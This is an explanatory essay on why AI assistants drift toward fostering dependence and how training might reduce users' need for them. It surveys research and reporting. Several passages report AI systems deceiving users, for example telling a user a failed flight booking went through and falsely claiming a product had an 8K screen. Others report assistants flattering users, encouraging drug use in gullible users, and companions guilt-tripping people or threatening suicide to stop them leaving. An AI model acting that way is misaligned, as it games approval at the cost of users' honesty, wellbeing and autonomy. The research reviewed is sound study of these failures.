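# Training AI assistants to reduce their users' need for them

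## What does it mean for an assistant to make itself less needed?

An AI assistant is a computer system that helps a person with tasks, advice or company. The term covers tutors, coding tools, companion chatbots and general-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Developers train most assistants to give replies that immediately win people's approval or pass an automatic check. A good human helper often has a longer-term aim. A mentor whose student keeps bringing coding problems will eventually notice that the student is learning to rely on the mentor instead of learning to code, and will change how they help. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) use this example in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* to describe what current assistants lack, and argue that developers should optimise for people's long-term capability and autonomy.

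Mira, an invented user, runs the office of a small building firm. She wants a spreadsheet formula that matches invoices to payments. She can't decide whether to leave her job and retrain as a nurse. She moved to a new city in the spring, and she talks to the assistant several evenings a week because she is lonely.

For the spreadsheet, less need means that some months later Mira can write the formula without the assistant, or at least spot a wrong one, or she knows which colleague to ask. For the career question, it means that she can work through a decision of that size by saying what she wants from a job, finding out what the training costs, hearing a friend's objections and making up her own mind. It can't require her to know the right answer, since there may not be one. For the loneliness, it would mean having a few people she can ring on a bad evening, rather than getting used to being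 alone, so that if the app went down for a weekend she would only be annoyed.

### Skill, judgement and connection

Mira's requests fall into three areas that an assistant can affect: skill, judgement (deciding for oneself) and human connection. This division has some support in psychology. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) starts from a theory that well-being depends on competence, autonomy and relatedness, and finds a conflict in each. Instant help may get something done without making the person more capable. Advice from a system that has come to know someone well may shape the preferences it is supposed to serve. Company from a machine may ease loneliness but also draw a person away from other people.

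Users describe much the same areas in their own words. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly what dependence on AI meant to them. Participants described people handing over their learning, their decisions, and their social and emotional work. One credited AI with better grades but also reported learning less. Another felt unable to decide anything before talking to a chatbot. Milton and colleagues drew these themes from the answers before interpreting them through self-determination theory, the tradition behind Kirk and colleagues' list, so the agreement is some evidence for that list.

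A user can gain in one area while losing in another. If Mira learns spreadsheets from an assistant, her skill improves, but she may stop asking the colleague at the next desk, and those questions may have been most of her conversation in a day. Some areas are also easier to observe than others. An examiner can mark a spreadsheet task, but there is no agreed way to mark a career decision or comfort, so the evidence on assistants is much stronger for skills than for emotional support.

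A person can also hand over their judgement without losing the ability to use it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found some in which users had the assistant write their romantic messages word for word, over dozens of exchanges. Some people who sent messages drafted by the assistant later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". They may have been able to write their own. Severe cases were rare (the most common severe pattern, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand), but they show why a test of ability alone would miss part of what matters.

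### Need, use and liking

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, many statements of need are incomplete until someone supplies a purpose. Mary might need a hat, for example, to avoid sunburn. The philosopher Brian Barry held that all needs work this way, so only the purposes matter morally. David Wiggins replied that for some needs the purpose is already fixed, because they are things a human being must have to avoid harm. Mira's need for a formula is like Mary's need for a hat. Her need for company looks more like the kind Wiggins had in mind, but the assistant is only one possible source of company.

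So need for an assistant depends on a person's goals. It is how much worse off the person would be, by those goals, if someone took the assistant away:

need = (how well the person does with the assistant) − (how well the person does without it)

Independence means being able to reach one's goals without the assistant, alone or with other people's help. It doesn't depend on the gap between how well a user does with the assistant and without it. A statistician who works five times faster with an assistant, but was doing fine before, has a large gap and is still independent. A developer could also shrink the gap by making the assistant worse, and the user would then need it less but would have gained nothing.

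Dependence, a narrower concept than need, is reliance that leaves a person unable to cope without the assistant, or that displaces abilities or relationships the person wants to keep. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates this sort of pattern from a single lapse in judgement. Accepting one piece of faulty code is overreliance, whereas overdependence is the habit of letting a system replace one's own judgement and learning, and it can develop even if every answer is correct.

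The words "wants to keep" exclude many cases. Sharma and colleagues, for example, don't regard a navigator who has GPS as disempowered by losing the ability to steer by the stars. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its assistant to behave, similarly describes acceptable reliance as the kind a person would endorse on reflection, and notes that someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. Whether reliance that people endorse can still be bad for them is disputed.

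How much people use an assistant is a poor guide to how much they need it. An accountant may use one all day for sums she could do herself, while an immigrant who uses one once a year, to understand a residence form, may need it badly. A third person tries it, gets nonsense and never returns, and a company that counted falling use as growing independence would score this as a success. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and also that it watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign of usefulness. Both can be true, but neither time spent nor frequency of return measures how the person would manage without ChatGPT.

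In Milton and colleagues' survey, chatbot use was only partly related to how dependent people felt. Frequency of use correlated with felt dependence at 0.53, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, and session length did not distinguish the 74 people who called themselves dependent from the rest. Those 74 also tended to disagree with the statements that existing questionnaires use to detect dependence. This is evidence about felt dependence, though, and people may misjudge what they could do alone.

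How much people like AI and how much they need it can also move in opposite directions over time. In the survey, people who felt dependent held warmer views of AI than the others. But *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reports that among 114 people studied for more than a year, self-rated dependence rose while both positive and negative attitudes to AI weakened. The rise in dependence was small, from 6.0 to 6.9 on a scale of 5 to 20, but a developer who tracked only enthusiasm would have missed it.

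### How developers train an assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which a language model predicts the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing and developers adjust it toward the text that came next. The resulting model can continue a document but doesn't reliably answer a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continued with George W. Bush and then moved on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the rights of plant breeders.

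Developers then train the model on examples of good replies, which teaches it the format of a conversation. Next they use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and the training process adjusts it toward those that earn a higher numerical reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the loop for ChatGPT: the model writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them, and an update makes higher-scoring responses more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. Over many repetitions, this pushes the model toward whatever earns high scores, which is its objective even if nobody has written it down.

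Much of the scoring is based on people comparing alternative replies and choosing the one they prefer. They can't judge every reply produced in training, so developers train a separate reward model to predict their preferences and use its predictions as the reward. Mathematics and code can often be scored more directly, by a program that compares the answer with the known solution or runs the code against tests. Lambert treats this training on checkable results as the newest part of the process. Companies combine several such signals. OpenAI's include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules, and whether users like them.

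### What a reward for one reply leaves out

Suppose Mira asks for her formula and the assistant returns a finished one, correct and ready to paste. She clicks the thumbs-up. If the developer also runs an automatic check, the formula passes. The reward for that reply is now settled, and nothing that happens to Mira later will alter it. If she still can't write the formula in six months, that fact appears nowhere in the training data. The checkable result is no better than the rating in this respect, since the formula works equally well whether or not Mira understands it. (Liu and colleagues did find, in randomised experiments, that a short session of AI help left people doing worse alone.)

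A person who rates a reply can guess at its later effects, and a company could ask its raters to favour replies that teach. But the rater's guess depends on beliefs that the reply has just influenced. An assistant can therefore get a better rating either by improving the outcome or by making the rater expect a better one.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) showed this happening in a simulated shop. A language model played a customer who could learn about three products only by talking to the assistant, then bought one or left without buying. The researchers scored the outcome separately from the customer's satisfaction. A purchase that lacked the feature the customer required scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. As the researchers trained the assistant on feedback given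 straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose and the outcome score fell below zero. In one case the assistant told a customer who required an 8K screen that two of the products had one, when none did.

The remedy was to show the customer a simulated outcome of the purchase before asking for feedback. An assistant trained this way improved on both satisfaction and the real score. The models were small and the training customers were artificial, but Liang and colleagues also tested the trained assistants with human participants. The participants got better results from the assistant trained with hindsight and were more satisfied with it.

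Weaker evidence from everyday use supports the same conclusion. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate their chatbot conversations immediately and again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation arriving by email. They collected 71 second ratings in two weeks. When people changed how much they trusted an answer, they mostly trusted it less, but eight people is a very small sample. Sharma and colleagues, with far more data, found that among conversations on which users had left feedback, those with a moderate or severe potential to distort a person's beliefs, values or actions received thumbs-up at above the usual rate. That could mean immediate approval is a poor measure of long-term interest or, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, that people really do like to defer.

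Hindsight of this kind extends the reward to the outcome of a purchase or a trip, but it still measures how things went with the assistant's advice, not how well Mira could manage without it. The central proposal is to reward an assistant for how well a person is doing later, by that person's own goals, with the assistant switched off. The obvious difficulties are that the reward would arrive late, a life without the assistant is hard to measure, a system could game the reward (earn a high reward without achieving what it was meant to measure), and the people involved would need to consent.

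## Why do assistants tend to keep people coming back, and what holds this in check?

Training and revenue both push assistants toward keeping people coming back. People tend to approve of replies that flatter them, so a model that learns from approval learns to flatter. Most companies also earn more from a user who stays than from one who no longer needs the product. Either pressure can exist without the other. For example, a university lab with nothing to sell can train a model that flatters, and a company with an honest model can still send users a notification every evening.

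### Flattery earns approval

Sycophancy is an assistant's habit of telling people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them. Cheng (2025) had people discuss a real conflict from their past with an AI model. Those who talked to a sycophantic model were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to return with similar problems. A developer who trained on ratings or return visits would therefore favour the sycophantic model, even without intending to harm users' relationships.

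On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model for most ChatGPT users, and it began validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them toward impulsive actions. The company started to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's early assessment, the update's combined changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, we can't tell from this episode how much of the damage came from the ratings.

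The account explains more clearly why nobody stopped the release. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and so did its A/B test, which gave a small share of users the new version and compared their behaviour with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the checks before launch measured sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the users' results. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, adds that the winning version did well because people returned to it more often, and that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over such problems even when the A/B test looks good.

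Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when an assistant is rewarded only for users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers repeatedly retrained the assistant on these ratings, using new conversations each round.

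Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a flight, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users gave a thumbs-down when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to say the booking had gone through. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist about an urge to use drugs or steal, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.

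That second setting assumed that everybody rewards encouragement, which is unlikely, since many people in a therapy conversation would give more credit to a hard truth. So Williams and colleagues wrote some users as independent people who reward good advice, and others as gullible or overdependent people who reward being indulged. When only 2% of users were gullible or overdependent, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while still advising the others properly. It did so even when the researchers removed the explicit hints that a user was gullible. Average satisfaction may therefore not reveal a problem with dependence, because 98% of these users were getting decent advice.

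The obvious fixes only partly worked. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour, up to three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations before training helped more, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying and instead started talking people out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change.

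The experiments used simulated users, small models and situations that the researchers had chosen because they expected trouble. Companies such as OpenAI also combine approval with other rewards. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how often commercial assistants manipulate people. They do show that a model can learn to manipulate without its developer intending it, even if the model starts out behaving safely.

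### Rewarding the conversation itself

A thumbs-up is at least somebody's opinion of a reply. Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with AI friends and fictional characters, tried doing without the opinion. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how the company trained a reward model to predict whether a user would keep talking. The label for each reply was simple:

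- 1 if the user went on to send at least K more messages
- 0 if the user did not

With K set to 1, the final reply of every conversation counts as a failure, even a kind goodnight to someone who needs to sleep. For each reply, the app generated four candidates and showed the user the one with the highest predicted score. The company also tried a reward model that predicted whether the user would press the button for a different reply, and one that combined the two aims. It compared each with the plain chatbot over thirty days.

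| What the reward model favoured | Change in average conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Across all the experiments, the largest gain in conversation length was about 70%. In the table, the reward that lengthened conversations most did least to bring people back, while the reward for merely avoiding unsatisfying replies doubled the gain in retention and hardly lengthened conversations. A company can therefore raise either time spent or return visits without raising the other much.

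The experiment is from an earlier period and used a small chatbot. The reward model only chose among the chatbot's replies and was not used to retrain it. The experiment is also not evidence of what Chai or anyone else does now. It is useful as a public record of a company making engagement the objective, on the stated assumption that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer.

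### Why use doesn't reveal what people want

Economists have long made that assumption, which they call revealed preference, and infer what people want from what they choose. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that it fails even for a company that cares only about its users' happiness. They imagine a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably welcome the refill.

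Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is in front of it. The long-run self has plans, and the model treats its preferences as what the person really wants. The user meets a series of items, such as posts or videos. Each is worth v on average to the long-run self, and the same time spent elsewhere is worth W. After each item, the long-run self still wants another with probability q. With probability p, the item hooks the impulsive self, and the user takes the next one without deciding to.

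If p is zero, people leave when they have had enough, so longer sessions do mean happier users. Once p is above zero, the user takes an average of p/(1 − p) further items after the long-run self has finished, and each costs W and gives nothing back. In this basic version, the average benefit of a session works out as:

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

If v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, a user wants five items on average and gains 5 from them. When p is 0.5, the user also views one wasted item on average, so the session lasts six items and the benefit is 4. If the company then finds stickier items that raise p to 0.9, the user views nine wasted items on average. The company sees the average session more than double to fourteen items, but the user's benefit falls to −4. The user's long-run self also decides whether to open the app, and it stops doing so once it expects a loss. The model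 thus reproduces the way some of a service's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

Kleinberg and colleagues had social media in mind, and their model fits some uses of assistants better than others. Mira doesn't get hooked on asking for spreadsheet formulas; she pastes them in and goes back to work. Her evening conversations are much more like the crisps, particularly if every reply ends with another question. Their model is also limited as an account of need, because the long-run self might be content to hand over every decision. An assistant that satisfied people's considered preferences would fix the crisps problem, but those people might still manage poorly without it.

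### What a company loses when users outgrow its product

A subscription business earns more from people who stay longer. If a constant share of subscribers cancels each month, the average subscriber pays a total equal to the monthly price divided by that share. ChatGPT Go, OpenAI's cheaper plan, launched in the United States in January 2026 at $8 a month. At a hypothetical cancellation rate of 5% a month, the average subscriber would pay $160 in total. If the assistant taught people so well that the hypothetical rate rose to 10%, the total would fall to $80.

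Subscription revenue depends more on whether users stay than on how much they use the assistant. A subscriber who learns to do half of the work alone and keeps paying is cheaper to serve, because each reply uses computing power. With advertising, though, a person who asks fewer questions sees fewer ads and earns the company less, because advertisers pay by the view or by the click, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar point in October 2024 when he said that ads somewhat misalign the user's incentives with the company's, as Tubefilter's *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a last resort business model* (2026) recalls.

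OpenAI announced ads anyway fifteen months later. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promised that ads would not influence answers and would appear separately, below them. It justified the ads as a way to give people who can't pay access to better models with fewer limits. This is a serious reason, since the immigrant with one residence form a year is better off with a free assistant that carries ads than with none. Keeping ads out of the answers addresses biased advice, but the company still benefits when Mira asks one more question. Under OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, free users could turn the ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages, which at least gives those who want to use ChatGPT less a reason to do so.

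How much business a company loses by teaching users to do things themselves depends on what else it can offer them. Someone who has learned to handle invoices with a general assistant may return for help with payroll, and may tell a colleague about the assistant. An app that sells only companionship stands to lose more, because it has nothing else to offer a user who makes good friends.

Dating apps have long faced a similar problem, because a successful match removes two customers at once. *Matchmaker Competition and Technology Provision* (2018), by Wu, Zhang and Padmanabhan, models a trade-off in which better matching attracts customers and lets a service charge them more, but also uses up its future customers faster. Whether better matching benefits the service overall depends on the market. The model describes incentives and doesn't prove that any particular app holds back good matches.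 Dating app customers generally know whether they have found a partner, but a user of an assistant may never find out what they could have learned to do.

### Companions that resist a goodbye

If these pressures shape products, the end of a conversation is a good place to look for their effects. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of conversations, the share containing a farewell ranged from 11% to 23%, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one. So the app often gets a clear signal that the user is about to leave.

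The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and said goodbye. Two people judged whether the companion's reply to the goodbye was manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they might miss, or acting as though the user needed permission to leave. PolyBuzz did this in 59% of cases, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%, an average of 37.4% across the five. The sixth app, Flourish, never did. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and it was the only one of the six with no paid extras.

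De Freitas and colleagues take this contrast as a sign that a company's aims shape what its app says, but one exception is weak evidence. The ranking also suggests that the link isn't simple, since Chai, which had published its method for rewarding longer conversations two years earlier, had the lowest rate of the five. Much of what companions say also comes from fiction and role-play, where characters often cling to each other. The audit shows that the behaviour is common on these apps, but it can't show that anybody trained for it.

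Replies that try to delay a goodbye do keep people chatting, at least briefly. In an experiment, 1,161 adults each chatted for fifteen minutes with an AI companion called Jessie, said goodbye and received one of six replies. After a plain goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 further messages. When Jessie said it wanted "to say one more thing" before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. A needy plea not to leave kept them for 42 seconds.

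Curiosity explained much of the response to the teaser, and anger accounted for some of the extra messages under every tactic, but enjoyment didn't explain the effect. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had carried on and found that in about three quarters, the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were just being polite, but a dashboard would have counted all of these extra messages as engagement.

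Customers punish such behaviour only in part. In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated, out of 100, how inclined they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 after a neutral goodbye and 70 after the needy plea. The teaser, which had kept people longest, scored 43, statistically no different from the neutral goodbye. A company that tracked its cancellations would learn to drop the plea and keep the teaser. These results are the stated intentions of paid participants after short encounters with an unfamiliar chatbot, so they can't show what happens over months of attachment.

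In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (September 2026), Chen and Hiniker looked at longer relationships. They interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI, and 13 of them shared parts of their chat histories. Participants described companions that ended every turn with a question, demanded reassurance and staged jealous quarrels. On one app, the companion would block a user after an argument, and she used up her free messages winning him back and then had to pay. One man, who was using ChatGPT rather than a companion app, told his companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it when "life starts getting better".

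The most alarming case was a companion that threatened suicide when a woman tried to end the relationship. It was playing a character that another user had based on a mentally ill figure from a novel, so the threat may have come from the story rather than from any engagement target. Chen and Hiniker conclude that these systems are designed to hold on to their users. Their evidence shows how this felt to the users, but a sample of 16 people, some found through their public posts, is not enough to show how common it is. Some of them valued the relationship a good deal, and one thought $40 was a fair price for what it did for his mental health.

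Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) point out in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* that companions also lack the ordinary endings of human relationships, such as moving away or growing up. They hypothesize, for others to test, that engagement targets and commercial incentives are among the likely causes of companions' harmful traits. As a precedent for a happier ending, they mention that some Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s, would grow up under a child's care, find a partner and leave home.

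### The case for counting return visits

A high return rate may mean that a product is useful, and OpenAI defends tracking it on those grounds. The company says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It argues that if ChatGPT helps people, they will want it to do more for them and will subscribe long term. In its advertising principles, OpenAI also says that it does not optimise for time spent. It has added reminders to take a break during long sessions, and has said that ChatGPT should help someone think through whether to leave a partner rather than give them an answer.

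Kleinberg and colleagues' model gives this position some support. In the model, a user's impulsive self prolongs a session, but their long-run self decides whether to start one, so a return visit is better evidence of real value than an extra half-hour. This seems right for many uses. An accountant who comes back to an assistant every morning, for example, presumably knows what she is getting from it.

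A person's decision to return is weaker evidence that a product is good for them when the product has affected the judgement behind that decision. Cheng's participants wanted to go back to the model that had told them they were right, and in April 2025 ChatGPT's users reportedly preferred the version that flattered them. Nothing suggests that they were acting on impulse. They had considered the product and liked it, partly because of what it had led them to believe about themselves. Notifications and habit, by contrast, can bring people back without much thought.

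Reports from inside OpenAI suggest that the company places real value on return visits. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a copy of the New York Times investigation, reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had the company start tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly usage in early 2023, which puzzled some researchers. By April 2025, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI made ChatGPT safer. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's code red crisis memo teases new model and ads in ChatGPT* reports that executives declared a "code orange" in October because the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. They set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

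Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) argues from this that growth was increasingly taking priority in the company's internal debates, and that the safety changes had reduced engagement. Its columnist discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, a competitor. The 5% goal doesn't contradict OpenAI's public statements, since a company can seek more daily users without wanting any of them to stay longer. But someone who used to ask ChatGPT every day and now manages alone counts against that goal as much as someone who left in disgust.

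### What the law forbids

Legislators have begun to regulate companion chatbots, mostly in response to suicides and to children's use. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell people they are talking to an AI wherever a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for handling suicidal thoughts. Operators must also, at least every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break. An earlier version of the bill directly targeted engagement by requiring operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

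New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, is narrower. It requires operators to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and to regularly notify users that the companion isn't human. Neither state's law prohibits a companion from pleading with someone who is trying to log off, as long as it has given its notices and avoids the topic of self-harm.

China's internet regulator proposed going much further in its December 2025 draft rules for human-like AI services. The rules would bar providers from making it a design goal to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction and dependence. Providers would have to watch for signs of dependence, step in when it became severe, and remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. Emotional companionship services would have to offer an easy way to exit and stop promptly when a user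 asked to leave, which would rule out most of the replies in De Freitas and colleagues' audit. This draft was issued for public consultation, so it is evidence of what the regulator wanted, not of what companies must now do.

None of the three texts requires an assistant to make its users need it less. Even the Chinese draft only forbids companies to cultivate dependence. An app that never pleaded, flattered or interrupted a goodbye could comply with all three while its users slowly lost skills and friendships. Regulation of dating apps has had a similar limit. Chen and Hiniker recount how Match Group enticed people to subscribe with messages that someone liked them, and how the US Federal Trade Commission eventually secured an order that restricted deceptive advertising and made cancelling simpler, but the order did not require Match to find partners for its users.

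## Do people lose ability when an assistant does the work?

Researchers usually run a withdrawal test to find out whether people's skills decline when they rely on an assistant. They let some people use an assistant, take it away, and compare their performance alone with that of people who never had it. A poor score may mean that someone has lost a skill, or that they never built it because the assistant did the work they would have learned from. Most of the experiments so far concern the second case, and all of them concern skill rather than emotional support.

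### Fractions and reading without GPT-5

Liu and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through fifteen fraction problems. Some had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first twelve, but the researchers removed it without warning for the last three. The comparison group did all fifteen alone. The researchers had given GPT-5 every problem and solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. There was no penalty for wrong answers, so Liu and colleagues treated skipping as giving up.

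On the last three problems, people who had previously had access to the assistant solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the comparison group solved 74% and skipped 11%. Part of this gap may come from how the researchers excluded participants. To leave out people who couldn't do fractions at all, they dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but such a person in the AI group could solve three by copying from GPT-5. The comparison group lost 43 of its 163 members (including any who failed an attention check) and the AI group lost only 6 of 191, so the AI group probably kept more weak performers.

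The second experiment, with 667 people, corrected this. Everyone first tried three easy fraction problems without help, and the researchers excluded people based on the results, which removed about 12% of each group. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar of solutions it had already seen and removed it when the AI group lost its assistant, in case the change of screen was distracting. This time the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the comparison group 77%. The AI group skipped slightly more problems, 10% against 7%, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The better estimate of the harm is therefore six percentage points, about a third of the first experiment's estimate.

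In the third experiment, 201 people answered practice questions for the reading section of the SAT, an American university admissions test. One group had GPT-5 for the first five questions and the other did not, and then both answered three more without it. On those three, the group that had GPT-5 earlier got 76% right and skipped 8%, while the other group got 89% right and skipped 1%.

Giving up could explain as much as half of that gap. Some of these people may have been able to answer the questions but not wanted to. They received a flat fee, lost nothing by skipping questions, and had just had an easier way of working taken away. Someone who needed the answer for their own purposes might have tried harder. Liu and colleagues also tested people immediately after sessions of about 15 minutes, so the effect might have faded by the next morning.

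### A new programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied a skill people learn at work. They asked 52 programmers to write two short programs using Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Nearly all had at least four years' experience. Half could use a chat assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, capable of writing the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

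The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the marks. (The paper gives 17%, and Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports averages of 50% with the assistant and 67% without.) They didn't finish significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to eleven minutes composing questions. Everyone with the assistant completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people working alone ran out of time.

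The gap was widest on questions about debugging. The group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. This is a concern for anyone who plans to supervise an assistant's code, since most of that job is finding mistakes. But none of these programmers lost knowledge they already had; the ones who used AI learned less about a new library in half an hour than they might have.

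### Asking for answers and asking for hints

The harm may depend on how people use an assistant. After Liu and colleagues' second experiment, the AI group reported what they had mainly used GPT-5 for.

| Use of GPT-5 | Share of the AI group | Final problems solved alone |
|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 61% | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Not used | 12% | 89% |
| Comparison group, without GPT-5 | – | 77% |

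People chose how to use the assistant, so the differences between the groups may not come from getting answers or hints. Those who ignored GPT-5 (third row) had practised in much the same way as the comparison group, yet they did far better. Since ignoring an assistant is unlikely to have improved their fractions, they were probably people who were already good at fractions or liked working things out. If such people tend not to ask for answers, the group that does ask will look worse whatever effect the assistant has. The groups had scored about the same beforehand, but on three easy fractions, which are a crude test of ability and an even less reliable test of determination.

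A fair comparison has to assign the kind of help at random. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the students practised, and then they sat a closed-book exam with problems similar to the practice ones. Some classes practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others had GPT Base, a plain chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to ask for the student's attempt, give hints and never provide the full solution.

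GPT Base raised practice grades by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. In the exam, the GPT Base classes did 17% worse than the textbook classes, while the GPT Tutor classes did about the same. The redesign largely removed the harm, but the GPT Tutor students' higher practice grades did not lead to better exam results.

Even this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of hints. According to the working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, GPT Tutor's instructions also contained the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. GPT Base had neither, and it was right only about half the time when the researchers asked it for answers. Bastani and colleagues checked whether its mistakes had misled students. On problems where GPT Base's reasoning was wrong more often, students scored lower in practice but did no worse on the matching exam problems. The researchers infer that most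 students were copying without reading the working. The most common message to GPT Base was a request for the answer.

The students misjudged how the assistants had affected their learning. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly believed they had done better in the exam.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to see how their programmers used the assistant, though here again the participants chose for themselves. Seven people who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, about the same as the group without AI, and four who had the assistant write everything averaged 39%. The highest average, 86%, came from only two people, who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood.

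In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) influenced how often people asked for help by changing how much of their score they gave up for it. The 124 participants earned points by solving logic puzzles, in which they put six objects in order using five clues. For twenty minutes in the middle of the experiment, two randomly chosen groups could give up a fraction of a point to see where one object belonged. One group gave up less than the other for each answer, and a third group had no help.

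After the help was removed, all three groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-help group was slower, taking 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 for the group that had never had help. All three had improved since the start on a combined measure of speed and accuracy. The cheap-help group improved least, but its shortfall met only a lenient statistical standard that chance alone would meet one time in ten. The number of requests people made was not linked to how much they improved, but those who spent more of their time working before they asked improved more. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that trying first matters more than asking rarely.

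In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), Li, Bianchi and colleagues had people play the last moves of a board game with an assistant that would reveal the best move on request. The players then faced similar positions alone. Among 111 people playing Othello, those who thought aloud to the assistant more often played better alone (a correlation of 0.36), and those who asked for the move more often played worse (−0.22). While the assistant was available, however, players who asked for moves more often scored better and thinking aloud made no difference, so a player judging by those scores would have concluded that asking was the better method.

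On average, those 111 people did about as well on the later positions as 100 others who had played throughout without AI. Li and colleagues also replayed real conversations with some messages reworded. Asking directly for the move got it more often, while asking about the previous move got a description of the board. Users can therefore get a different kind of help by asking differently, but the replays had no human players, so they didn't measure whether this would improve anyone's later play.

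### Help that left people better off alone

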